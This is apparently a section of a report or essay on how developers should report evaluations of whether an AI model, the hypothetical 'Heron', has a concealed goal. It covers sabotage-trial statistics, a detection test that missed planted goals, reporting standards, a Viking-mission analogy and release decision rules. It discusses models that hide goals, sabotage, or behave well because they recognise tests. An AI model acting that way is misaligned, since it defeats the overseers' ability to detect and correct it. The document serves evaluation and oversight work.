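Sixty trials without sabotage are hard to reconcile with a sabotage rate above about 4.9 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. A model that sabotaged one trial in 1,000 would get through all 60 without an incident 94 per cent of the time. It would take about 3,000 clean trials to bring the upper limit down to that rate.

The 4.9 per cent limit applies only under the tested conditions, and only if the trials are independent. If the evaluators ran six scenarios ten times each, and Heron's behaviour depended entirely on the scenario, they would have only six independent trials and an upper limit of 39 per cent. The 4.9 per cent figure is also not the chance that Heron has a concealed goal, because a model could have one and act on it only in circumstances that none of the trials resembled.

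Here is a misleading summary of these results:

> In extensive testing, including 60 opportunities for sabotage, Heron showed no sign of a concealed goal. Our detection method has a false-positive rate of only 10 per cent.

Each statement is true. But the false-positive rate tells readers how far to trust a flag, and there was no flag. They needed the rate at which the test misses concealed goals, which is 40 per cent at best. A sounder summary would be:

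> We do not know whether Heron has a concealed goal. Our test did not flag it, but the same test missed eight of the 20 models in which we had planted such a goal. Heron attempted no sabotage in 60 trials, so a rate above about 5 per cent would probably have shown up under those conditions. It may have behaved well because it recognised the tests.

A newspaper that prints only the words before the colon still informs its readers correctly. If it prints the whole first sentence, they also learn something definite, which they never did from the Viking team's "impossible to say". The developer can't stop someone from quoting "our test did not flag it" alone, but anyone who does has to cut into the middle of a sentence.

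### What existing standards cover

STREAM has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues refined with 23 outside experts. It covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria concern how well developers report their tests, so a report can comply even if the tests are poor. Several criteria still suit other hidden properties, and McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects.

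| Template item | Closest match among STREAM's criteria |
|---|---|
| Measurement apart from interpretation | Partial: scores, and conclusions linked to them, but no rule about keeping them separate |
| Criterion set in advance | Good: thresholds, and whether the developer registered its interpretation beforehand |
| Error rates and where they come from | Partial: how strongly a score can show that a capability is present or absent |
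| Surviving rival explanations | Partial: notable uncertainties, and results under other test conditions |
| Conflicts between tests | Partial: how much each test contributed to the conclusion |
| Faults and corrections | Partial: problems while testing the human comparison group |
| Raw records | Weak: one sample question and answer |
| Dissenting readings | Good: notable disagreements and how the developer handled them |
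| What would settle the matter | Partial: evidence that would have changed the conclusion |
| Self-contained summary sentence | None |

The best available figures on compliance are old. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and eight of these were met fully. No single report came close to meeting all 16. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented one in the Opus report met 11 of 23.

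None of the three met the remaining seven criteria. One concerns "falsification" conditions, the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but didn't say what combination of results would have changed its overall judgement. All three reports predate STREAM, so they are a baseline and not evidence of whether developers follow the standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but there appears to be no newer count.

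Public bodies have since issued broader guidance, most of it voluntary. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST promised guidelines for other kinds of test. The International Network built on that draft in July but left out both propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so they bear most directly on concealed goals.

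ISED's minimum list is closer to the template. It includes the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits on interpretation and any conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists similar technical details and the checks evaluators performed to validate their results.

Reporting obligations are strongest in Europe. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's code must submit a safety report before they release a model and update it as the risks change. The International Network notes that signatories' evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results under test conditions hold in the real world. A developer that took this requirement seriously would have to ask whether the goals it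 plants resemble natural ones.

Published AI evaluations usually omit details needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one of these basic details was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, test and scoring method. When a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, the outside parties gave 16.6 per cent of the details and the developers gave none. For 98.2 per cent of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold about half the time.

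Most of those benchmarks measure skills that a model can demonstrate, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for tests of concealed goals. There is little reason to expect developers to document those harder tests better unless they are asked to. The form of that request is also undecided. The UK AI Security Institute lists the flexibility of report templates as an open question.

### Would the template have helped Viking?

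We can test the template by imagining that the Viking team had used it. The answers in this table are judgements, because nobody can check what would have happened in 1976.

| Over-reading | Most relevant item | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A positive result means life | Where the error rates come from | Probably |
| Klein's remarks on two experiments, run together in Time | Self-contained summary sentence | Probably |
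| Two blank Utopia runs as good evidence that some soils gave no signal | Faults and corrections | Yes, for readers of the 1977 paper |
| "No organics on Mars, no life on Mars" | Sensitivity | Hardly, and it might have done harm |
| Levin's later conclusion that Viking detected microbes | Surviving rival explanations | Not for Levin, perhaps for his readers |
| Later summaries that Viking found Mars lifeless | Self-contained summary sentence | A little |

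The clearest improvement would have been to state where the error rates came from. If Klein had been required to give the source for his claim that a false positive was extremely unlikely, he would have had to limit the claim to Earth soils, which he could have done without new evidence.

Stating the GC-MS's sensitivity more prominently might have made matters worse. The figure was impressive and nobody had thought of perchlorate, so Soffen's conclusion would have looked even safer. A measured error rate can give false confidence when a new case differs from the old ones in a way nobody suspects. At best, the template would have made the team write that it had never tried the instrument on Martian soil, and readers might well have taken that for a formality.

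Soffen and Levin both knew Viking's instruments and data thoroughly, yet they came to opposite conclusions, each stronger than the evidence supported. Better reporting helps people who lack information much more than it helps experts who weigh the same information differently, but it does let others see where an expert's judgement goes beyond the measurements.

The template would do least to change how later writers retell a result. Later writers treated the Biemann team's explanation of the chlorine compounds as established, despite good records and a properly hedged paper. A self-contained sentence might have slowed the drift towards "no life" by giving them something short and accurate to copy, though they could still have shortened it.

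### Do the caveats bury the message?

A report that covers all ten items will be long, and a reader may miss the result. Klein had a similar problem at his rushed congressional hearing. A company could also use the length deliberately, by putting an awkward fact deep in the report and later saying it had disclosed it.

When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. The summary can be even shorter, because it needs only the caveats that would change a reader's conclusion. The eight missed models belong in the first sentence of Heron's summary, because they are why the result should not reassure readers. The interval around 12 out of 20 can go in the body, and the software settings in an appendix. Reuel and colleagues similarly present the same records in separate views for researchers and policy readers.

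This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone has to choose which caveats matter, and a developer will be tempted to choose mild ones. An outside reviewer could write the summary sentence, or at least be allowed to publish a different one beside it.

### Separating the evidence from the decision

The word "inconclusive" describes the evidence but doesn't determine what to do about it, so people who have already made up their minds can use it to support either decision. A developer can say that no test found anything wrong and release the model. An opponent can keep demanding another year of testing because the danger hasn't been ruled out, and no finite series of tests will exclude every concealed goal.

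Decision-makers do need a default, because a model is either on the market or it isn't. But the right default depends on what is at stake, which the test results don't reveal. Let *p* be the chance that Heron has a concealed goal, *H* the expected harm from releasing it if it does, and *D* the cost of holding it back. If holding it back avoids the harm, and costs the same whether or not Heron has the goal, releasing it is the better choice when:

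p × H < D, or p < D / H

If the harm would be 15 times the loss from delay, the threshold is about 6.7 per cent, so a developer that accepts the 4.7 per cent estimate would release Heron, and one that accepts 9.0 per cent would hold it back. At 100 times the loss, the threshold is 1 per cent and both should hold it back. At five times, the threshold is 20 per cent and both should release it.

The argument over whether planted goals resemble natural ones therefore affects the decision only when the threshold falls between the two estimates. In that case, more testing is worthwhile. Otherwise, the developer can act while acknowledging that the result is inconclusive. The report should show the figures for harm and delay because they will be rough and open to dispute, and seeing them lets critics tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about the stakes.

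For this reason, the evaluators should write the evidential report and the people responsible for the release should write the decision, each under their own names. McCaslin and colleagues want a model report to explain how the conclusions affected the developer's actions, and this explanation can go under a separate heading. It should be explicit, because readers tend to infer the finding from the decision. They are less likely to do so if they read "We released Heron because we judged the remaining risk acceptable, although our tests did not settle whether it has a concealed goal" than if they read a release announcement with a link to the test results.

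The developer should set the decision rule before the results arrive, for the same reason that scientists fix a criterion in advance. The rule also affects how good the tests will be. If the developer may release any model that its tests don't flag, it gains from using insensitive tests. If it has to show that the chance of a concealed goal is below 6.7 per cent, insensitive tests make that harder. Heron, for example, passes with a test sensitivity of 60 per cent but fails with 20 per cent.

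The rule needs a deadline as well as a threshold, so that the decision isn't delayed indefinitely. The developer might hold Heron back for eight weeks while evaluators run the test they have named as most likely to settle the matter. It would then decide on the available evidence, using the less favourable estimate if the dispute remains. McCaslin and colleagues would also have developers disclose how long their staff had to consider the results before release. The report should include this figure even if it is only two days.
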